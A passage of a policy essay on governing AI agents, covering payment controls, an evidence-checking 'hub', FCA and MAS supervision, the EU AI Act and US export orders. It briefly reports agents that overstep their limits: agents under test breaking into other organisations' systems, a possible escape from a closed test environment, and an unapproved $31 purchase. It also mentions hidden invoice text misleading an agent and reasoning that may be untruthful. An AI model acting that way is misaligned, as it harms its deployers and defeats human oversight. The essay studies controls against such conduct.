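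Naming someone responsible matters because organisations have tried to blame their software. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. According to Reed and colleagues, the country's data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

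The company can also limit the agent's authority, for example by letting it pay no more than 10,000 dollars, and only to suppliers on an approved list. The payment to the new supplier would then go to a person, because it is over the limit and the supplier is not on the list. The bank can enforce the same limit on the account, which helps if the company's own software fails. The limit has to apply to the total paid to each supplier, or someone could avoid it by splitting the invoice. Errors involving amounts below the limit would still get past it.

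Separation of duties means that whoever adds a supplier to the list cannot also release the payment. Companies adopt this rule to protect themselves, and external auditors check whether they follow it. Here the control most likely to catch the fraudster is a call from a purchasing clerk, who looks up the supplier's telephone number independently and learns that the supplier never sent the invoice.

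A company can also weaken this safeguard by accident. If it gives the clerk's job to a second agent running on the same model, the same forged email may fool both agents, and the company has only made the same check twice. Permissions can also combine badly. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) lists this among the ways that sound controls fail together. For example, one agent may have permission to add suppliers and another to pay any supplier on the list. Together they can pay a stranger without either exceeding its authority.

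### Evidence before the money moves

The usual safeguard before an irreversible act is a human signature. It works if the manager reads what she signs, but a manager with two hundred approvals a day will soon stop reading. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes that the agent should also have to bring evidence from independent sources, which a separate program checks. His own examples are releasing software and prescribing drugs. For the payment, his procedure would work like this:

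1. The agent declares that it wants to pay this supplier 40,000 dollars. The separate program, which he calls the hub, issues a random identifier for this payment and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects the evidence. The purchasing system confirms the order, the warehouse confirms delivery, and a bank service confirms who owns the receiving account. Each source signs its answer with a secret cryptographic key, and the signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.
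3. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, belongs to this payment and has not expired, and that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, such as paying only if the amount matches the order, the goods have arrived, the account belongs to the supplier and two people have approved. Unless the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub refuses.
4. The hub makes the payment itself or gives the agent a permission that works for this payment alone. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces.

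The agent can make any plan, but it never has the power to pay. It cannot forge the evidence because it has no keys, and it cannot reuse evidence from an earlier payment because the identifier would not match. If the order was for 4,000 dollars, the hub will not pay 40,000, however confident the agent is. Hidden text in the invoice may mislead the agent, but it does not change the order or the delivery record. The hub also does not need a truthful account of the agent's reasoning, a requirement that causes problems for most oversight of agents.

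This approach has gaps, and Salfeld-Nebgen lists most of them. The hub can verify that the warehouse signed a delivery record but not that the parts arrived. A fact can change between the check and the payment, although a short expiry time reduces that risk. Someone must decide in advance which actions need evidence, and the hub does not govern any action that person forgets. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. He compares this to a doctor who completes all the paperwork for a prescription with an illegitimate purpose. If the manager ordered parts that the company doesn't need, the money will be wasted even though all the evidence is true.

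So far, a proof of concept shows that the procedure can run, but not how many bad payments it would stop in a working company. Collecting evidence also takes time and engineering work, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the procedure for high-stakes actions rather than routine ones. A few minutes' delay hardly matters for a 40,000-dollar payment, but checking a 30-dollar stationery bill could easily cost more than the errors it would prevent.

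### What the bank, the log and the off-switch add

Once the company releases the payment, the bank applies its own checks. The law already requires large banks and card networks to know who their customers are, watch for money laundering and enforce sanctions, as Denton explains in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*. These checks may catch a supplier under sanctions or an account that other victims have reported. They are likely to miss a fraudster with a new account and a clean record, and no bank will ask whether the company needed the parts. Once the money has left, recovering it depends on how fast someone notices and whether the receiving account still holds it.

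Logs help the company notice the agent's mistakes and may show how the 40,000 dollars were lost. An internal auditor comparing the log with the invoices could find that the agent had paid the same bill twice, or had treated three other new suppliers in the same way. The log should record the evidence and permissions behind each payment, not only the agent's explanation, which may be false.

The last control is suspension. The company can revoke the agent's access and the bank can refuse its instructions, which stops further payments but does not reverse any already made. Suspension also requires someone with the authority to order it at any hour, and another way to pay suppliers in the meantime. A company that has dismissed its accounts clerks will hesitate to switch the agent off, which is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma.

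None of these controls requires a new AI law. But the controls most likely to catch a false supplier or a wrong amount are those the company imposes on itself, while the bank's legal duties cover a narrower set of errors. How well existing institutions govern agents therefore varies between firms, unless a supervisor requires minimum controls. Financial supervisors have the power to do that, and their recent work shows what it involves.

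### British duties and the limits of human accountability

The FCA regulates firms' use of AI mainly through duties that apply however a firm does its work, and it has no special rulebook for AI. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives are personally accountable for their part of the business and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June 2026 that legislation "will never keep up" with AI, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. He wants the regulator to rely more on judgement when it intervenes and to keep detailed rules for some areas.

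Mills tested this approach against 140 written submissions and concluded that the framework remains sound. No firm asked for the Senior Managers Regime to change. He also worked out where it will come under strain, using five roles that a person may play:

- An operator uses AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- A consultant hears its recommendations and decides.
- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
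- An observer watches while the AI acts within agreed limits.

He finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles. It works less well for the approver, who still authorises every action but may not understand how the system arrived at what she is signing. With an observer, it is even harder to tell who had meaningful control. The manager in the invoice example becomes an observer as soon as she stops approving individual payments and only reads a weekly summary.

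The Consumer Duty runs into the same difficulty. Mills doubts that agreeing once at the start counts as informed consent to the thousands of small decisions an agent might make about someone's savings, and the customer may lose money before noticing. Payment rules have a similar gap because they assume that a human approves each payment. Mills recommends that the FCA help develop standards for identifying agents, limiting what they may do and revoking their permission. He would prefer to do this through Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms, but acknowledges that the programme may mature more slowly than the agents it is supposed to govern.

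The FCA is relying on existing duties to govern AI agents. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are, but the law firm expects the regulator to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. A publication on good and poor practice is due by the end of 2026. Until the FCA explains what counts as "reasonable steps" to control an agent, the executives who must take them can only guess. Banks may therefore deploy agents more or less widely than the rules allow, depending on how cautious they are.

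### Singapore's checkpoint for every action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has worked out the mechanics in more detail. In July 2026 it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a paper it developed with eight companies including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. PYMNTS describes four components. One identifies the agent and what it may do, one stores the rules that apply to it, one checks each proposed action against those rules, and one logs the decision. The system then allows the action, allows it but flags it for review, holds it for a person to approve, or refuses it. With sensible settings, a regular payment to a familiar supplier would go straight through, and the 40,000 dollars would wait for a manager's approval.

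SAFR resembles Salfeld-Nebgen's hub but differs in emphasis. Its checkpoints keep actions within the agent's mandate and risk limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), while the hub requires outside proof that the relevant facts are true. If a fraudster changed a listed supplier's bank details, a 9,000-dollar payment to that supplier would still fall within the agent's limits, and only a check on the account would stop it. A bank could reasonably use limits for all payments and require outside proof for the few that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

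Industry participants have tested SAFR in payments, wealth management and customer advice, but it is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. They call for clear accountability and for controls in proportion to the risk. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they take effect a year later and that institutions may introduce them in phases. Institutions also answer for AI that other companies develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions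 remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A Singaporean bank could not excuse a bad payment by blaming the company that built its agent. MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

Customers' own agents are a separate problem because the bank neither chose them nor controls them. The head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, discussed enabling safe AI agents in a November speech, *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026). *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (Goh, 2026) reports his advice that consumers should not share their logins with agents yet, because safeguards are still too weak. An agent that signs in with its user's password looks to the bank like the user, so the bank cannot apply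 a lower limit to it or suspend it separately. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to check an agent's identity and authority.

Singapore has gone further than most countries in setting detailed controls for agents in finance, but even its example shows how slowly existing institutions can move. The detailed controls are voluntary, the general guidelines do not apply until October 2027, and the identity protocol is still a plan. A supervisor that mainly advises the public to keep agents away from their accounts is taking a precautionary position, at least for now.

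### Payment networks as a point of control

Identity checks at each bank would not settle who could stop an agent that used many banks at once. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, suggested cutting off such an agent's access to payment networks in a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views. An agent needs money to hire people, rent computers or buy advertising, and most money moves through a few networks such as Visa and SWIFT. Authorities can see, measure and block these transactions. Withdrawing access could therefore work as an off-switch for agents that can't be shut down at any single point.

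He suggests that authorities could require people to register any wallet that an agent controls, limit how much the agent may spend or on what, flag unusual payments, and prepare to cut off agents in high-risk situations. People would keep their present freedom over their own money. Authorities could also easily loosen the controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated, which makes the proposal a good example of adaptive regulation that starts fairly strict.

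An agent could get around this by holding and spending cryptocurrency under a pseudonym. Denton replies that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so the agent would have to convert its cryptocurrency through an exchange that authorities can monitor. His reply is reasonable as long as most suppliers and workers keep that preference, and he does not claim that they always will.

A greater limitation is that payment networks can monitor only payments. An agent can delete a database or break into a server without buying anything. Even among payments, many errors look normal. Denton mentions a journalist at the *Washington Post* whose OpenAI agent spent 31 dollars on a dozen eggs without asking him. This looked like an ordinary grocery order to a card network, and only the customer knew he had not approved it. Payment controls are better suited to stopping an agent from acquiring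 resources on a large scale than to checking whether it did what its user wanted.

### Does supervision after the fact still work?

Reed and colleagues studied British regulation of finance, data protection and online platforms, along with the EU's AI Act, and concluded that retrospective supervision no longer manages risk effectively once systems act autonomously. Supervisors normally examine what went wrong, ask the firm why, and tell the rest of the industry how to avoid it. This process breaks down with agents because they cannot give a reliable reason for what they did, and their decisions vary, so one failure is weak evidence of whether the same agent or a similar one will fail in the same way again.

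Firms may also prefer not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against them and makes it harder to plausibly claim ignorance. For example, a bank that finds its lending agent is biased may have to answer to several regulators at once.

Supervisors can learn from many failures even when they cannot explain a single one. For example, they can measure how many payments in every 100,000 are wrong, and whether that number falls after banks start checking the recipient's account. Road safety authorities learn from accidents in this way without explaining every driver's decision. However, the figures for one model may not apply to its replacement, so supervisors would need the data quickly and would have to know when a firm changed its model.

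Reed and colleagues would keep existing institutions. They think outcomes, guidance and risk management are still the right tools, but supervision has to happen while the system is running. Reviewers would see logs and test results in real time and might have the power to suspend an agent. Firms would also have to use technical controls to limit what an agent can do, because a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. The checkpoints in Singapore and Salfeld-Nebgen's hub both fit this description. Reed and colleagues' criticism is therefore much more damaging to a regime that relies on audits and lawsuits than to one that stops a payment before it is sent.

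Supervising thousands of firms in real time will need AI. Mills recommends that the FCA build agents that monitor outcomes across firms, propose inquiries and draft requests for information. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene, so the FCA's agents would never go beyond the stage at which a person approves their actions. This limit is sensible, but supervisors would be tempted to approve without reading, like the manager with two hundred payments. If the FCA's agents ran on the same models as the banks' agents, they might overlook the same errors.

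### When every agent passes its own check

Watching agents one at a time can miss harm that they cause together. Agents that run on similar models at different firms may reach similar conclusions without coordinating, and all sell the same shares or refuse the same customers. Mills regards such risks, which no single firm can see, as the most significant change for the FCA to monitor.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, at Santander's AI laboratory, show with a simple example that it can also happen within one bank. Each lending agent scores applicants using the formula μ − λ*s*, where μ is the agent's estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness, *s* is the uncertainty of that estimate, and λ is how cautious the agent is. Two applicants both have estimates of 640, λ is 1, and the pass mark is 600. The applicant with a long credit history has an uncertainty of 20, so she scores 620 and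 gets the loan, while the one with a short history has an uncertainty of 60, so he scores 580 and is refused.

An auditor who checks that each agent treats equal scores equally will find no fault with any decision. Yet people with short credit histories get fewer loans as a group, even if they are just as likely to repay. The proof shows that such failures can occur, and the simulation illustrates how, but neither shows how common they are in real banks.

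The remedy is to monitor the combined results of all the agents as well as the conduct of each. Fair-lending law can already hold a bank responsible for the pattern of its loans, whatever its individual employees or agents intended, but many firms lack the monitoring to detect such a pattern before a court does.

### Is ordinary law enough?

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) rejects the idea in Narayanan and Kapoor's title that AI is a normal technology. She does not believe that "normal legal methods" alone can regulate it. Courts and markets work only if people can find out whom they are dealing with. When an agent spends days signing contracts and placing orders, the other parties may not know whose agent it is, which would leave them unable to sue.

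Hadfield would make registration a condition of doing business. The law would require each agent to have a public, traceable identity, linked to a person or company if the law holds them responsible for the agent. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers in many countries must check that a new employee has the right to work. A regulator could then revoke a dangerous agent's registration, and the agent's customers and suppliers would have to stop dealing with it. In the payment example, the bank would refuse an instruction from an agent whose registration had been revoked, even if the company had not yet noticed anything wrong.

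Her proposal departs less from existing institutions than her opening suggests. States have long kept registers of companies, cars and doctors, and MAS is working towards something similar for finance. Unlike those who would rely on existing law, she wants legislatures to build the register before agents are everywhere. She seems right about identity, because a court or a bank can do little with an agent it cannot trace, and adding identities to millions of agents afterwards would be far harder. Registration does less against an agent that deals with nobody, such as one that breaks into a computer, because no one has the chance to check its registration first.

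Another obstacle, Hadfield argues, is that most knowledge about advanced models stays inside the companies that build them, so ordinary regulators cannot write good technical requirements. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed licensing private firms to do this work. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum error rate, and the licensed firms would compete to work out how AI companies should achieve it. The government would have to check the licensed firms' results closely, because AI companies would choose their own regulators and have a reason to choose lenient ones.

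### Agents outside regulated sectors

Bank supervisors can demand logs and question executives, but usually no equivalent supervisor oversees an agent that schedules repairs for tenants or edits a company's customer records. In Singapore, MAS can set expectations for every bank, while IMDA's framework for agents in the wider economy is voluntary. Sylvia Lim asked in Parliament what would turn that framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). In another reply, MDDI stressed that organisations should assign oversight roles and keep people accountable. That is good advice, but the companies that most need it are the least likely to follow it voluntarily.

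The boundary is a problem even within finance. British law regulates activities such as giving personal investment advice, and a general-purpose chatbot may influence a decision without clearly carrying out any of them. Mills found that about 26 percent of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they may have no formal route to redress. Banks complain that they cannot offer similarly personal help without meeting obligations that do not apply to the chatbots. Mills recommended that the FCA review the boundary within three to six months and seek stronger powers in the longer term, including over suppliers that many firms depend on.

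Regulated firms can use contracts to pass some of the rules on to their suppliers. When a British financial firm outsources important work, the FCA requires it to make the supplier disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. Reed and colleagues report that outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Regulated firms could put the same pressure on AI developers, although Reed and colleagues expect developers to resist making promises about agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Regulating foreign developers directly may also prompt objections from their home governments.

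General law covers everyone else, as Thierer says. A landlord whose agent fails to act on a dangerous fault is still responsible for the building, and a company whose agent misleads customers is still subject to consumer law. But these laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and they do not require the landlord to name a responsible person, keep a log or limit the agent's authority. A legislature could require these three controls of any business whose agents can take irreversible actions, without deciding in advance which models are dangerous. This would extend controls that are ordinary in banks to firms that have never needed them before.

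## What do rules set in advance require of agents today?

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force, but it does not require a company that uses an agent to handle invoices to name a responsible person, keep a log or limit what the agent may pay. The Act applies such duties only to uses that legislators listed as high-risk, and places separate duties on the developers of the most capable models. The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for advanced models on 2 June 2026, and ten days later his government forced Anthropic to withdraw two such models.

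### Two routes into the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent will usually contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system. The Act can therefore impose duties for the system, depending on what the agent is for, and for the model, depending on how capable it is.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers usually do this assessment themselves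 and don't need a regulator's approval. A few uses, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, are illegal regardless of what evidence the provider offers.

Under the second route, a developer has extra duties if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. These duties apply even if every agent built on the model does harmless office work.

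### An office agent and a recruitment agent

Suppose a software firm builds two agents on the same advanced model. One is an office agent that pays invoices, answers routine email and keeps calendars. The other is a recruitment agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the best ones to interviews.

| | Office agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Class** | Not high-risk, if the provider genuinely excludes high-risk uses | High-risk, because employment is a listed area |
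| **Provider's duties before sale** | No conformity assessment | Risk management, bias checks, accuracy and robustness, design for human oversight, conformity assessment, entry in an EU database |
| **Duties of the company that uses it** | No duty under the Act to monitor the agent or keep logs | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent, keep logs, inform applicants |
| **High-risk duties start** | Never, unless its purpose changes | 2 December 2027 |

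The office agent is the harder of the two to classify because it could do almost anything on a computer, including sorting job applications. Its classification depends largely on what its provider says it is for. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026, in which the Commission would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A firm could therefore probably keep its agent out of the high-risk class if it sold the agent for invoices, email and calendars and ruled out personnel decisions in all of these documents, but it would struggle to do so if it advertised the agent for every office task.

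Other cases are less clear. In one study, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains a company's employees on the job, which might count as vocational education.

If the office agent stays out of the high-risk class, the AI Act imposes few duties on the firm that sells it. But Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers of agents also have duties under other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

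A customer can also change the agent's class after buying it. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Under the amended Act, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then share technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it clearly told customers not to adapt the system for high-risk uses.

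By excluding recruitment, the firm keeps its office agent out of the high-risk class and, under this exception, also avoids having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. A ten-person company whose office manager asks the agent to rank job applicants could therefore end up with a manufacturer's duties but without the information it needs to fulfil them.

Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it ranked applicants lower if their CVs mentioned women's activities. The AI Act requires providers of recruitment agents to examine their data for such biases and allows them to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this procedure suits a single round of testing and correction, while an agent that adapts to new tasks would need repeated checks. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services,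 and deployers of high-risk systems for certain credit and insurance uses must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This duty does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses a recruitment agent.

### High-risk duties wait until December 2027

Legislators originally planned to apply the high-risk duties to stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment agent, from August 2026. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, approved the delay on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

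A major reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues expected these by the end of 2026. Even the finished standards will leave much for providers to decide. The one on accuracy, for example, gives metrics and methods but does not specify how accurate a system must be before it goes on sale.

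Until December 2027, employers can let agents rank applicants without meeting any of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Discrimination and data protection law already apply to these employers, but neither requires the agent's provider to complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

### What the developer of the model must do

The duties for general-purpose models are already in force. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke failures, and must reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details, and a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

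The Code's procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model in realistic conditions, including with the tools an agent would have, and usually involves independent evaluators.
3. It works through scenarios and estimates the possible harm.
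4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements in the model's capabilities.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

A developer that expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk must notify the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. Around the time of release, the developer also submits a report on its tests and safeguards.

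This procedure puts the burden of evidence on the developer, as supporters of precaution want. But the developer also chooses the tests it considers "appropriate" and decides whether the results are good enough. The Code lists safeguards designed for agents, such as ways of identifying them and monitoring incidents, but does not require any of them.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code is better at preventing harm from a single request, such as one for malware, than harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps.

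Neither of the Act's two routes covers most ordinary mistakes by office agents. Paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use, and one wrong payment is far too small to be a systemic risk, so the company may lose 40,000 dollars without anyone having broken the Act.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues' objection to sorting products by intended use is part of a wider criticism that the AI Act regulates models and systems rather than how agents operate. If a customer connects the office agent to a bank account after the provider has assessed the agent, its legal class stays the same because paying suppliers is not a listed use. The firm that built the tool connecting the agent to the bank may have no duties under the Act, since toolmakers are neither model providers nor system providers.

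They also criticise the Act for setting requirements that suit systems whose risks remain fairly stable. Accuracy, for example, is easy to define for software that recognises images, but much harder for an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance, because people can reasonably disagree about who should come first. The robustness requirement fits agents better, but the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safes as remedies. A backup does not help when an agent is working normally but pursuing its goal by means nobody wanted.

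The Act partly meets this criticism by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. However, they need only consider risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. A provider could argue that this duty does not cover harm from a customer's choice of tools.

The most practical criticism concerns the deployer, who decides what the agent may access but has the lightest duties. The provider of a high-risk agent must design it so that people can oversee it and stop it, and must tell the deployer how to do both. The deployer must appoint competent people, monitor the agent and suspend it when serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the deployer has no clear obligation to implement the provider's oversight measures.

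Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so the provider could instruct them to require a human signature for every rejection of an applicant. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to complex oversight arrangements. Even if it does, the deployer's limits will be only as strict as the provider makes them, and a provider competing for customers has little reason to make them strict. Europe could close this gap without improving how it classifies agents, by requiring deployers to limit agents' permissions and prove that their oversight works.

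### The AI Office begins to enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

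After agents under test broke into other organisations' systems, the EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

The office has stronger powers than requesting information. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

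The AI Office needs expertise to use these powers well. It had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI rather than supervise it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, a private organisation whose 30 employees study almost only the risks of frontier agents. They estimate that senior technical staff at the office earn between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Without enough of its own testers, the office will have to rely heavily on evidence from the companies it supervises.

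### Can the AI Office act on a model still in testing?

The AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a provider places a product on the market. Lawyers disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply if a model causes damage before then. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's reply that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run.

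The text of the Act partly supports the Commission. The duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development, and developers must notify the AI Office about some models during training. But the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test becomes "real-world" if an agent accidentally escapes a closed environment.

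Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the office has the powers it needs, but he too spoke of recalling models "placed on the EU market". The Commission therefore seems to have a stronger case for imposing duties than for applying remedies. It can plausibly require a developer to assess a prototype's dangers, but it can't recall one that the developer never released.

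Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also doubts that market restrictions would prevent another incident, because the developer could say that it had shut the model down and moved on to a different one. He suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Cutting off access would limit what the agent can do during a test, and it would be useful regardless of when the model is released.

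### The American scheme for access before release

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

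The order drew opposite criticisms within a week. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) called its structure sound but argued that the order should have been mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the ordinary process of making rules and holding officials accountable, a criticism that soon became more pressing.

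On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those on its own staff. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government's letter gave no specific evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger justified the order.

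The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Such an order also affects companies that use agents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses may have to control any agent that automatically sends requests to an export-controlled model. Such a request can count as an export if a foreign employee uses the agent, even inside the United States. An American manufacturer could therefore have to restrict its invoice agent because of a clerk's nationality, even though the agent's payments had not changed.

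### Is this licensing in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Months after finishing its voluntary framework, the government had still not published it, so it was unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

Conner makes the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration reportedly approved a general release. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the request as optional. He adds that a president could use the same power to favour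 political allies or a company in which he has invested.

Conner seems right about the practical effect, because a company that expects the government to withdraw its product will ask permission before launching it. But two cases in one summer do not prove that every advanced model now needs permission, and OpenAI did formally agree to the delay. The arrangement is in some ways worse than a licence, because a licensing authority normally publishes its standard, gives reasons for refusing an application and allows an appeal.

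Conner and Anthropic object to the lack of rules on how officials use the government's power to block a release, not to the power itself. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and judicial review. In its statement, Anthropic likewise asks for a transparent process set out in statute.

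### Constitutional limits on an American licence

A statute would also make licensing easier to defend in court. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Compulsory licensing of advanced AI would very likely be such a decision. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only limited room to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

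The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may set a further limit. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are speech, but still recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections.

Such protections could reverse the burden of proof that a precautionary licence places on the developer, who must show that its model is safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was not protected speech. If courts treated publishing weights like showing a film, Congress could still require a licence, but officials might have to justify each refusal promptly before a judge. That would be difficult if their main reason was that nobody yet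 knew how dangerous the model was.

Limits on what agents do are less open to this objection. A rule that an agent may not transfer more than $10,000 without a signature regulates a payment, which the deployer would struggle to present as speech.

### American states and China

Some American states have binding laws on advanced AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act place their main duties on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in this approach, because regulators do not have to predict how customers will use each product. But a small company can build or deploy a dangerous agent without falling under either law.

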